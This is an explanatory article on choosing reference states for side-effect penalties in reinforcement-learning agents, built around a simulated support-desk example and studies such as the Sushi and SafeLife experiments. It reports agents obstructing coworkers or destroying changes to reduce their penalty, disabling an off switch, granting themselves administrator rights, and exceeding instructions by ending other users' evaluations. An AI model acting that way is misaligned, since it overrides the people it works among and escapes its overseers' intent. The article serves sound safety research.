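# Reference states for side-effect penalties in simulated environments that change on their own

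## Side-effect penalties and simulated workplaces where others also act

A side-effect penalty, also called an *impact penalty* or *impact regularizer*, is a deduction from an AI agent's reward that grows with how much the agent has changed its surroundings. Researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more. To compute the penalty, a designer has to compare the current state of the world with another state, the *reference state*, which most papers call the baseline.

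If only the agent can change the environment, then it caused every difference between the current state and the starting state. But in the simulated offices where developers now train and test agents, coworkers, customers and automatic jobs also make changes. With a badly chosen reference state, the agent loses reward for changes that others made, and it may even gain reward by preventing them.

### Why penalise side effects in general

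A designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room and rewards it for getting the box to the far side. The reward doesn't depend on the vases along the way, so if knocking one over saves a second, the robot does better by knocking it over. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give this example along with that of a program that removes a computer virus and deletes files it could have spared. Both are side effects, meaning changes that the task did not need and the designer did not want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, narrow the term to effects that would remain even if the agent found the best possible way to earn its reward. By their definition, side effects result from a flaw in the reward, so better learning won't remove them.

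The designer could patch the reward by adding a deduction for broken vases, then one for deleted files, and so on. This can work for an agent that stays in one narrow setting, but it takes a lot of human effort and scales badly. Lindner and colleagues explain why by splitting the reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers can usually anticipate what belongs in the task part because they have the task in mind, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. This resembles the *frame problem* from early AI research, in which describing an action requires specifying both what it changes and everything it leaves alone.

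A general penalty on change avoids the need to specify the environment part. Lindner and colleagues justify it with earlier work by Shah and colleagues, who observed that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If so, the environment part would consist mostly of instructions not to disturb things, which a penalty on large changes roughly approximates. The argument is weaker for an office than for a living room, because much in an office is supposed to change every day.

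Another, more ambitious motive is the hope that "achieve this and otherwise do little" will be easier to build into a powerful AI than the full range of human values. Naiff and Goel (2023) describe this hope in *Low-impact agency* but are cautious about it, because "doing little" is hard to define.

Real agents have caused damage of roughly this kind. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic described a researcher asking an earlier version to end one evaluation on a server. The model ended all users' similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved, though not entirely free of such tendencies.

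Newer models do better on tests designed to provoke destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in simulated messaging, email and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources as traps. Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of the tasks, compared with 2.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were tested without the policy that normally tells them when to ask the user first. OpenAI adds that observing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

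### The penalty formula

In the version that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives this total at every step $t$:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

In words: task reward, minus β times the deviation of the actual state from the reference state. The symbols mean the following.

- $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there.
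- $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward, the number the designer wrote for getting the job done.
- $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state after the action. The index is one higher because an action taken at step $t$ first shows up in the next state.
- $s'_{t+1}$, with the prime mark, is the reference state for that same moment.
- $d$ is the *deviation measure*, the rule that turns the difference between those two states into a number.
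- β (beta) is a scale that the designer sets. It fixes how much task reward one unit of deviation costs.

β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of breakage. An agent in a hurry can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer route, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. As an invented example, suppose the detour loses 1 point of task reward, the omelette earns 50 points and needs two eggs, and each broken object adds 1 to the deviation, with the penalty deducted once. The agent spares the vase if β is above 1 and makes the omelette if 2β is below 50, so any β between 1 and 25 gives the behaviour the designer wanted. At β = 0.5 the agent would break the vase, and at β = 30 it would not make the omelette.

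A flat prohibition on making the starting state unreachable would stop the agent from ever making an omelette, however large the reward. That is the main argument for a penalty over a constraint. The drawback is that somebody has to pick β, and the right range depends on rewards and deviations that the designer may not know beforehand.

Krakovna and colleagues' more lasting contribution was to treat the reference state and the deviation measure as separate choices. Lindner and colleagues write nearly the same formula, with λ in place of β, and note that it covers most proposals in the field. The separation is useful because the two choices cause different faults. If an agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, the deviation measure is at fault, and changing the reference state won't help. The reference state is the choice to examine when an agent obstructs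 other people to keep its penalty down, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

Naiff and Goel list another ingredient, a model that predicts how an action will affect the world. In a simulator, the designer already has much of this model, because the simulator computes each action's effects.

### Three deviation measures

Software workplaces store their state as records: orders, notes, settings, calendar entries. The simplest measure counts the records that differ between the actual state and the reference state. It belongs to a family that Naiff and Goel describe, in which the designer fixes a long list of features of the world and measures the distance between their values in the two states. A count takes little compute and is easy to check by hand, but it gives every record the same weight, so losing a customer complaint adds as much to the penalty as changing a font.

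**Relative reachability.** This measure, from Krakovna and colleagues, concerns what the agent can still bring about. For every possible state of the world it takes how reachable that state is from the reference state and how reachable it is from the actual state, keeps only the losses, and averages them:

$$\text{loss of reach} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; z) - R(s; z)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the reference state, $z$ runs over all $N$ possible states, and $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$. In the simplest version, $R$ is the agent's maximum probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$. A discounted version assigns lower reachability to states that take more steps to reach, so it also penalizes changes the agent could reverse.

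If a state records only whether each of three vases is intact or broken, there are eight states, all reachable while all three are intact. Breaking one vase makes four of the eight permanently unreachable, so the deviation is 4/8. Breaking all three leaves only one reachable state, so the deviation is 7/8. An older measure, which only considers whether the agent can return to the reference state, gives the maximum of 1 in both cases.

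Krakovna and colleagues tested that older measure in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or push it sideways and take a slightly longer route. The agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement after either push, so both receive the same penalty and it has no reason to take the longer route. The older measure failed this test with every reference state they tried. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, because a cornered box rules out more future states.

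**Attainable utility.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced states with goals. The designer picks $M$ other reward functions, which can be quite arbitrary, and compares how well the agent could do on each of them from the actual state and from the reference state:

$$\text{change in prospects} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{g} \big|V_g(s) - V_g(s')\big|$$

$g$ runs over the chosen goals, and $V_g(s)$ is the most the agent could earn on goal $g$ starting from state $s$. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, which is the main practical difference from relative reachability as defined above. Suppose an agent at a support desk gives itself administrator rights, which it could later give up. One record has changed, so the count rises by one. No state has become harder to reach, so relative reachability gives zero. Attainable utility can rise sharply because many goals have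 become easier. Naiff and Goel regard this as an advantage of the measure, since it discourages an agent from gathering power that its task does not require.

Both of the more elaborate measures track what *the agent* can do, so in an office they register a change that makes life harder for a coworker only if it also alters the agent's own options. They also require a lot of computation. Thirty records with two possible values each already make more than a billion states, while the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues used small grid worlds.

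Every measure of side effects depends on a judgment about what matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that finds its actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, but enough to shift the planets' orbits noticeably within a billion years. If side effects were measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. A list of records has a milder form of the same weakness, because someone decided which things should have a record.

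### Simulators with a clock and other people

For years, the usual test environment for an agent stood still between the agent's actions. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a set of tests in a simulated organisation, contrasts itself with that older design, in which "the world waits while the agent thinks". Each turn the agent takes uses a fixed amount of simulated time, so deadlines and the end of the working day arrive after the same number of turns for a fast model and a slow one. Other simulators go further, including the one described in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), where the clock keeps running while the model composes its answer.

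Simulated workplaces have also become more populated. *AutoBuddy* (2026) uses a language model to expand a business specification into a staffed company, and gives that company a dated history of transactions, reports and emails, along with tools for customer support, sales and finance. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) adds a simulated user with a private goal and limited knowledge, who reviews each stretch of the agent's work, corrects misunderstandings and edits the shared files directly.

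Here, an *other actor* is anything besides the agent that changes such a world, such as a person or a timer. A *background change* is a change by another actor that would have happened without the agent. Background changes have different triggers.

A *scheduled* change happens at a time fixed in advance, like a nightly clean-up or a meeting that starts at ten. If the designer runs the simulation twice, the change happens at the same time in both runs.

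*Random* changes depend on chance. Froger and colleagues, for example, inject irrelevant events such as spam emails and make tools fail at random. Two runs can then end differently even if the agent does the same things in both.

*Reactive* changes depend on what the agent does. A coworker in *CoworkerBench* acts when something the agent sends or alters reaches that coworker, or when the task's script triggers the action. Reactive changes don't fit the definition of a background change well. A customer might have written in anyway, but the message would have been different, so it is unclear how much of it to attribute to the agent.

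The distinction between scheduled and reactive also applies to individual events. The script in *CoworkerBench* can trigger an event at a set time or in response to something the agent does. An event triggered by the agent's action is reactive, even though someone wrote it in advance. An event is scheduled only if it would have happened in the same form had the agent behaved differently.

Agents already have difficulty working around other people's changes, even when nobody is obstructing anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a user's changes, planted in the agent's workspace, survive the task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on preserving the changes and 0.44 on both preserving them and finishing the job correctly.

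### A shared support desk

A very small workplace is enough to compare reference states by hand. An agent works at a support desk, and its task is to refund order A. At step 3, a scheduled job will delete four expired drafts, and at step 4, a coworker, Dana, will correct the address on order B. For now, Dana's correction works like a scheduled change. She makes it at step 4 whatever the agent has been doing, unless something physically stops her.

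The agent might behave in any of these ways:

- CLEAN refunds order A and does nothing else.
- CARELESS refunds order A and also erases a note on order C.
- BLOCKER refunds order A, but pauses the clean-up job at step 1 and locks order B at step 2. The job then never runs, and Dana cannot save her correction.

The desk ends up as follows.

| Record | CLEAN | CARELESS | BLOCKER |
|---|---|---|---|
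| Order A | refunded | refunded | refunded |
| Four expired drafts | deleted | deleted | still there |
| Address on order B | corrected | corrected | still wrong |
| Note on order C | intact | erased | intact |
| Clean-up job's setting | on | on | paused |
| Lock on order B | absent | absent | present |

The deviation measure is the plain count of records, other than order A, that differ from the reference state at the end. The job's on/off setting and the lock each count as one record, so with the four drafts, the address and the note, eight records can add to the total. The formula above deducts a penalty at every step, but to keep the arithmetic short, the example counts only once, after both the job and Dana have had their turn.

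The count excludes Order A because the example assumes that whoever computes the penalty knows which change the customer requested. Some simulators can supply this information. For its business tasks, *AutoBuddy* computes the correct final state of each named record from the company's data and rules. The assumption is still generous, because a real refund would also change a payment ledger and probably send the customer an email, and somebody would have to decide whether those changes are part of the request.

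## Comparing with the starting state

The simplest reference state is the world as the agent found it. In the penalty formula, the reference is then the same at every step:

$$s'_{t+1} = s_0$$

where $s_0$ is the state when the episode began. The designer saves a copy of all the records, lets the agent work, and counts what differs from the copy.

If the agent is the only source of change, comparing the current state with a saved copy of the starting state is exactly right, because the copy also shows how the world would look if the agent had done nothing.

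The method is also easy to compute, because it needs no second run of the simulator and no model of how the world behaves. Partly for that reason, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) used it to train agents on grid puzzles designed to measure side effects. Testers of language-model agents use the same comparison. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives agents tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It saves the database tables before and after each task and lists every row that the agent added, deleted or altered. The agent fails if it makes any change that isn't part of the task, except to a few exempt fields. This is a pass-or-fail test and not a training penalty, but the comparison is sound because each run has its own isolated copy of the software, which nobody else can change.

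### Scoring the support desk

While the agent works, the clean-up job and Dana change five of the support desk's records, and the comparison with the starting state attributes all five changes to the agent.

| Behaviour | Records that differ from the start | Penalty at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | four drafts, address on order B | 5 |
| CARELESS | four drafts, address on order B, note on order C | 6 |
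| BLOCKER | clean-up job's setting, lock on order B | 2 |

CLEAN did only what the customer asked but loses 5 points for work other people did. BLOCKER loses only 2 because the drafts and the wrong address are unchanged from the start.

No choice of β fixes this. All three behaviours earn the same task reward, so BLOCKER scores 3β more than CLEAN for any β above zero. Deducting the penalty at every step doesn't help either. Over a ten-step episode, CLEAN would lose 39 points and BLOCKER 19, since the missing drafts and the corrected address are penalised again at each later step.

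All of BLOCKER's advantage comes from pausing the job, which changes one record and keeps four from changing. The lock changes one record and protects one, so it lowers the penalty only if Dana meant to edit more than one. The agent could reduce its penalty to 0 by switching the job back on and removing the lock after step 4, provided the clean-up isn't due again until the next night and Dana doesn't retry. It could also let both changes happen, then recreate the drafts and put the wrong address back.

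This is interference, in which the agent obstructs others for a reason unrelated to its task. It happens when the agent can prevent a change and would lose fewer points by doing so than it would from the change itself. If the agent couldn't stop or undo the five changes, it would lose the same 5 points whatever it did, so the wrong deduction wouldn't alter its best course of action. Office agents can often interfere, because the tools that let them edit a shared calendar or ticket also let them overwrite a coworker's edits.

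### The Sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a study published in 2018 and revised in 2019. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. They combined three reference states (the starting state and two based on doing nothing) with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and *unreachability*, the older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the reference state. They also varied whether states that take longer to reach count for less, and whether gains count as well as losses.

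Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration fading out over the first 9,000. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, was 1 for the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 for the unwanted behaviour. For every penalty in every test world, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance score. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

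In the Sushi world, a dish moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. On the way, it can step into the dish, which takes the dish off the belt, or go around it in the same number of steps, so the task reward favors neither route.

An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8. With the starting state as the reference, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the person's food away. Once someone has eaten the dish, no action can bring it back, and the penalty counts that loss against the agent. With the same measures, both references based on doing nothing gave near-perfect scores.

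The search over β makes the result stronger evidence, because each penalty was tried at eight values and could have done well at any of them. Even the smallest β was above zero, and taking the dish did not reduce the task reward, so this case matches the support desk case.

The unreachability penalty, measured against the starting state, did not produce interference in the Sushi world, but only because the agent can't restore that state whatever it does. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 1 and has the same effect as no penalty, so it wouldn't have discouraged real damage either.

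Starting-state penalties did well in other tests in the study, including one in which the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt. In another test, agents could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode early. All the starting-state penalties kept them from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible.

This is early, small-scale evidence. The researchers themselves call the worlds simplistic and present the experiments as a proof of concept.

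### Larger worlds and newer agents

Wainwright and Eckersley found the same fault using neural networks in a much larger world, SafeLife. It follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In one set of levels, the agent earns points for removing red cells. There are fragile green patterns nearby, and objects called spawners keep producing yellow cells at random. The agent loses λ points when a cell departs from its starting value and regains them by resetting the cell. The agent therefore earns reward for undoing changes made by spawners.

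The results below are averages over 100 levels, each played ten times. Performance is a share of the maximum possible, and the researchers scaled the two kinds of disruption similarly.

| Penalty weight λ | Task performance | Disruption of green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

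Yellow cells appear at random, so their score is about 0.1 even if the agent never goes near them. At λ = 0.5, the agent spared the green patterns slightly more often but disrupted the yellow ones almost completely. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the agent was destroying new cells to bring the board closer to its starting state. Its average episode also grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. At λ = 1.5, it hardly did the task.

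Interference didn't occur in every task. When the task was to build patterns instead of removing them, disruption of the yellow cells stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5. In removal levels without spawners, where the method's assumption holds, a penalty of λ = 1.0 reduced green damage from 0.27 to 0.19 and lowered performance only from 0.76 to 0.70.

A starting-state penalty can also stop an agent from learning. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents with a similar penalty in SafeLife. On still levels, the agents caused few side effects but earned less reward than agents trained with other methods. On levels with spawners, they usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. Wainwright and Eckersley suggest this happens because the penalty varies so much by chance that it drowns out the reward for the task.

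Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with language-model agents. The closest recent work, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), reports that 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of 2,211 runs of email, calendar and ticket tasks. This suggests that side effects are common enough to be worth penalising, at least in models of that generation. But nobody had trained those models with a starting-state penalty, so the figure doesn't show whether such training would teach them to obstruct coworkers.

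The reward calculation in the support desk example applies to any agent that learns from reward. We don't know how readily a language model would find the loophole. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the agent tries, and a model that has learned normal office behaviour from human writing may rarely try locking a colleague out.

### The assumption that the world starts out as people want it

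Using the starting state as a standard makes sense only if that state was good in some way. The usual argument that it was comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, a robot enters a room where Alice has been walking around and finds an intact vase in the middle. Most careless routes would have broken the vase, so Alice probably took care to avoid it. The state of the room is therefore evidence about what Alice wants, even if she never mentioned the vase.

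This is a good argument for leaving the vase alone, but a weaker one for keeping everything as it is. In another example, a robot finds apple trees and a basket with two apples in it. The robot can sensibly infer that Alice is harvesting apples and would like more of them in the basket. A penalty on departures from the starting state would count each additional apple as damage.

The support desk has the same problem. The starting state contains expired drafts because the clean-up job hasn't run yet, and the address on order B is wrong because Dana hasn't corrected it yet. A snapshot of that state doesn't distinguish unfinished work from things that people want to keep.

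Shah and colleagues penalized one agent for any departure from the starting values of a list of features, including the position of a toy train running around a track. The agent immediately broke the train to keep it in place. Their own method inferred which preferences would explain how the room came to look as it did. A preference about the train's position didn't help explain this, so the method gave that feature no weight, and the agent using the method walked around the train.

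Krakovna and colleagues had expected that method to cause interference in changing worlds, because it too relies on the starting state. It did not do so in the train test, but Shah and colleagues had given it a full model of how the world changes. The main attraction of a snapshot is that it needs no such model.

The cruder starting-state penalty did better than the inference method in one test. A vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so her behavior gave no evidence that she cared about it. The robot using the inference method broke the vase, while the one with the starting-state penalty avoided it. Penalizing changes from the starting state protects things that nobody has yet needed to protect, which is an advantage where little changes.

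Most researchers working on side-effect penalties have nevertheless stopped using the starting state for comparison. Naiff and Goel set it aside because of interference, and Lindner and colleagues noted in 2021 that recent work mainly compared the world with one in which the agent does nothing.

### Freezing the clock and ignoring fields

A designer who wants to keep the snapshot can try to remove the background changes, either from the world or from the comparison.

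Removing them from the world means stopping the simulator's clock, and how much that helps depends on when the clock stops. Some simulators pause only while the model is thinking. *RT-Safe* (2026), a safety test for agents moving among simulated pedestrians and vehicles, has a mode that pauses everything while the agent decides and resumes when it acts. This prevents collisions while a slow model is deciding, but the pedestrians still end up in different places from where they started. In the support-desk example, with this kind of pause, the clean-up job would still run at step 3 and CLEAN would still lose 5 points.

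Stopping the job and Dana for the whole episode corrects the scores. CLEAN then loses nothing, CARELESS loses 1 and BLOCKER loses 2. Pysklo and colleagues achieve essentially the same thing by isolating each run, which is reasonable for testing whether an agent can file a document correctly. But the agent no longer works alongside anyone. It gets no practice at noticing that Dana has edited an order, and its designer can't observe whether it would overwrite Dana's correction. In some simulators, including *ARE* (2025), the platform Gaia2 runs on, a moving clock is part of the test.

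The other repair is an *ignore list* of fields that the comparison skips because the designer expects them to change. Pysklo and colleagues use one for details such as the time of a record's last update. This does little harm because the software fills in such fields automatically and few people would care if one were off by a second.

Dana's address correction is different. If the designer adds the four drafts and order B's address to the list, the three original behaviours get sensible scores. But suppose a fourth behaviour, OVERWRITER, refunds order A and then puts a new, wrong address on order B at step 5.

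| Behaviour | Plain snapshot | World frozen for the whole episode | Drafts and address ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CARELESS | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| BLOCKER | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| OVERWRITER | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With the ignore list, OVERWRITER gets the same perfect score as CLEAN, although a customer's parcel will go to the wrong house. The plain snapshot doesn't distinguish the two either, because it records only that the address has changed.

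The list also tends to exempt important fields, because the fields that coworkers change most often are the ones the business depends on, such as addresses, order statuses and meeting times. If an administrator sometimes pauses the clean-up job or locks an order, those two records belong on the list as well, and BLOCKER's penalty falls to 0. In a busy office, a list long enough to prevent false penalties would leave much of the important work unprotected.

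The designer can keep these records in the comparison by listing the value each should have at the end: drafts deleted, address corrected, job on, no lock. OVERWRITER would then lose 1 point and BLOCKER 7, four for the drafts and one each for the address, the setting and the lock. Such a list takes a few minutes to write for a nightly job and one predictable coworker. But in writing it, the designer is predicting what the desk would look like without the agent, so a comparison that uses the list no longer has the starting state as its reference.

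## Comparing with a run in which the agent does nothing

A simulator can work out what the desk would look like without the agent, so nobody has to list the final values by hand. The designer starts a second run from the same beginning, has the agent do nothing in it, and compares the two runs. In the penalty formula, the reference becomes

$$s'_{t+1} = I^{\,t+1}(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $I$ advances the simulator by one step while the agent does nothing. The exponent means that the simulator does this $t+1$ times in a row. This is the *whole-episode do-nothing reference*, which most papers call the inaction baseline or initial inaction baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a scenario without any action by the agent as a common reference in research on side effects.

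This comparison can also be used to grade agents. Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with a penalty measured from the starting state, but they calculated the disruption scores in the SafeLife table above by comparing each level with a copy that ran for the same time without the agent.

### Forking the simulator

The second run starts from a *fork*, a copy of the simulator's full state. The procedure has four steps.

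1. Pause the simulator before the agent's first action and copy everything in it.
2. Run the copy with a do-nothing action wherever the agent would have acted.
3. Stop the copy when its clock shows the same time as the clock in the actual run.
4. Apply the deviation measure to the two states.

"Everything" includes state that the visible records don't show, such as scheduled jobs and Dana's memory. If the designer forgets to copy the queue of scheduled jobs, the clean-up job never runs in the fork, and CLEAN loses 4 points for drafts that the job deleted. Suppose also that Dana plans to correct the address on order B because the customer phoned that morning. A copy of Dana without memory of the call leaves the address alone, and CLEAN loses another point.

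Several groups have built tools for copying an agent's surroundings, mostly to let agents retry a step or to make testing more efficient. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, fork simulated customer-service conversations to see how an agent copes with different replies from the same customer. Each copy includes the conversation so far, the agent's state, the data behind its tools, the simulated customer's context and the random seed (a number that fixes the simulator's chance events).

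All these parts have to come from the same moment. If the designer copied the drafts just before the clean-up job ran and the job queue just after, the fork would contain four expired drafts and no job to delete them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Planarian* that parts captured separately can describe a state that never existed. Their system copies files and running programs together, between the agent's tool calls.

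Making the copy now takes little time. In the software environments of coding agents, little changes from one step to the next, so *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) copies only the changes. It can start up to 64 forks from one prepared environment in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each.

Running the copy may take much more computation, especially if language models play the coworkers and customers. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) keeps a simulated crowd of more than 12,000 people practical to run by calling the model for a person only when that person's circumstances change. The designer can also reuse the do-nothing run. It doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so in a simulator without chance events, one run saved at each point in time is enough for every attempt from the same starting state. Training methods often make dozens of such attempts.

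### Matching the clocks

Unlike a snapshot of the starting state, the do-nothing reference can change from step to step. In the support desk example, the do-nothing run still contains four expired drafts at step 2 but none at step 3. Comparing step 3 of the agent's run with step 2 of the do-nothing run would therefore penalize the agent for a deletion that happens without it.

Counting steps doesn't always prevent this. If the clock runs while the model thinks, as in the simulator that Froger and colleagues use, five actions might take the agent five minutes, while five do-nothing actions take no time. A clean-up job due after three minutes would then run in the actual world but not in the fork. Both runs need to reach the same simulated time, however many actions that takes.

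The dependence on time also complicates training. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) points out that the penalty no longer depends only on the previous state and the latest action. A desk in the same state can receive a different penalty an hour later. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that this doesn't happen. One fix is to compute a single penalty by running both the agent and the do-nothing rule forward from the start and comparing the results. In an office simulator, the clock is usually part of the state anyway, and an agent that can see the clock can learn which changes to expect by a given time.

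### The support desk again

The do-nothing run leaves the desk as CLEAN does, except that nobody refunds order A, a record that the count leaves out.

| Behaviour | Records that differ from the do-nothing run | Penalty at β = 1 | Penalty with the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | none | 0 | 5 |
| CARELESS | note on order C | 1 | 6 |
| BLOCKER | four drafts, address on order B, clean-up job's setting, lock on order B | 7 | 2 |
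| OVERWRITER | address on order B | 1 | 5 |

CLEAN now scores 7β more than BLOCKER, whereas it scored 3β less when the reference was the starting state. BLOCKER can't get its points back by switching the job on and removing the lock at the end of the day, because five records would still be wrong. To get them back, it would have to let the job and Dana finish their work. If the penalty were deducted at every step of a ten-step episode, CLEAN would still lose nothing and BLOCKER would lose 58 points.

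The scores match those from the hand-written list of final values, but the designer didn't need to know about Dana's plans, an advantage that matters more as the office grows.

An agent that does nothing always scores 0 on this penalty, so it is also worth checking how much task reward the do-nothing run earns. Some tasks reward an agent for doing nothing. *τ-bench*, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database stays the same whether the agent refuses or never answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that it passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

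Using a do-nothing reference in training would make such tasks worse. An agent that does nothing earns the full task reward with no penalty, while one that looks up the ticket and sends a polite refusal may lose a point for the new message. A designer who runs the fork before training can find these tasks and change their reward.

### Never switched on, or switched on and idle

"The agent does nothing" can mean that nobody ever switched it on, or that it is on duty and never acts.

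Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which the AI never starts as the reference state. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the world it expects with the one it would expect if the signal had been blocked. One complication they note is that people would probably just try again if the AI failed to start.

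Krakovna and colleagues (2018) chose the idle agent, which takes a do-nothing action at every step. Naiff and Goel suggest that a language model's do-nothing action could be an empty output. The idle agent is easier to simulate, but people may still know that it is there. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent's presence can influence its surroundings even if it never acts.

In an office where people expect replies, the two worlds can differ considerably. Suppose the customer who wants a refund for order A writes to the desk. If the agent was never switched on, the message goes to Dana, who makes the refund and never gets round to correcting the address on order B. If the agent is switched on but idle, Dana corrects the address as planned, while the customer sends two reminders and then a complaint to the manager. CLEAN answers promptly, so the customer sends none of these messages,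 and Dana corrects the address. CLEAN therefore loses 1 point for the corrected address when compared with the never-switched-on world, and 3 points for the missing messages when compared with the idle world.

Both deductions penalize good consequences of answering a customer, so neither meaning gets this case right. The never-switched-on reference can also bring interference back. Dana's correction of order B now counts as a deviation, and the agent could avoid the deduction by locking the order until she gives up and then removing the lock. Armstrong and Levinstein propose hiding from people whether the AI is running, so that only its decisions can make a difference. That might work for an AI sealed in a laboratory, but not for a support desk, which has to answer its customers.

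For a training penalty, a run with an idle agent seems the better default comparison, because the agent can choose whether to act but not whether the company deploys it. A company that wants to know whether the agent was worth deploying should compare with a run without the agent.

### A formal definition of interference

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test for interference, which is whether the agent still has a reason to do anything when the task reward is removed.

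Their definition uses a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing actions. Let $\pi'$ be the default policy, here doing nothing. Let $r_{\text{aux}}$ be the *auxiliary reward*, meaning whatever the designer adds to the task reward to discourage side effects. A penalty is an auxiliary reward with a minus sign. With the task reward set to zero, a policy $\pi$ is worth

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

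The factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi$ beats the default:

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

On the support desk, with one deduction at the end and no discounting, the starting-state penalty fails this test. Without any reward for the refund, an idle agent gets −5β, while an agent that pauses the job and locks order B gets −2β.

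An idle agent can't lower its do-nothing penalty by acting. Its world is the reference world, so the count of differing records is zero, and a count can't be negative. The same argument covers any deviation measure that is never negative and gives zero for two identical states. It doesn't cover the never-switched-on reference, under which an idle agent can start out with a penalty and so has something to gain by acting.

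### The proof for future tasks

The auxiliary reward in the 2020 paper is slightly different, so it needs a longer proof. Krakovna and colleagues reason that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks.

Each future task $i$ is to reach a goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes up. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps in the best route from state $s$ to the goal. The reward for reaching the goal shrinks by a factor γ with every step, so in a deterministic environment the task is worth $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ from state $s$. If the agent can't reach the goal, the task is worth nothing.

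On its own, this reward causes interference. In the paper's two-state example, the default action leads from state 0 to state 1, with no way back, and the other action keeps the agent in state 0, from which both states remain reachable. At γ = 0.99, the agent gains by preventing the move to state 1, unless a future task in state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as one in state 0.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent. It starts the future task from $s'_T$, the state that the do-nothing run has reached at step $T$, while the real agent starts from $s_T$. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal, so the slower one decides what the task is worth:

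$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\; N_i(s'_T))}$$

The real agent now gains nothing from preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway, because the second agent never reaches the goal that depends on that option.

1. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as either one, so $\max(N_i(s_T), N_i(s'_T)) \ge N_i(s'_T)$.
2. Since γ is below 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller value, so $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))} \le \gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$.
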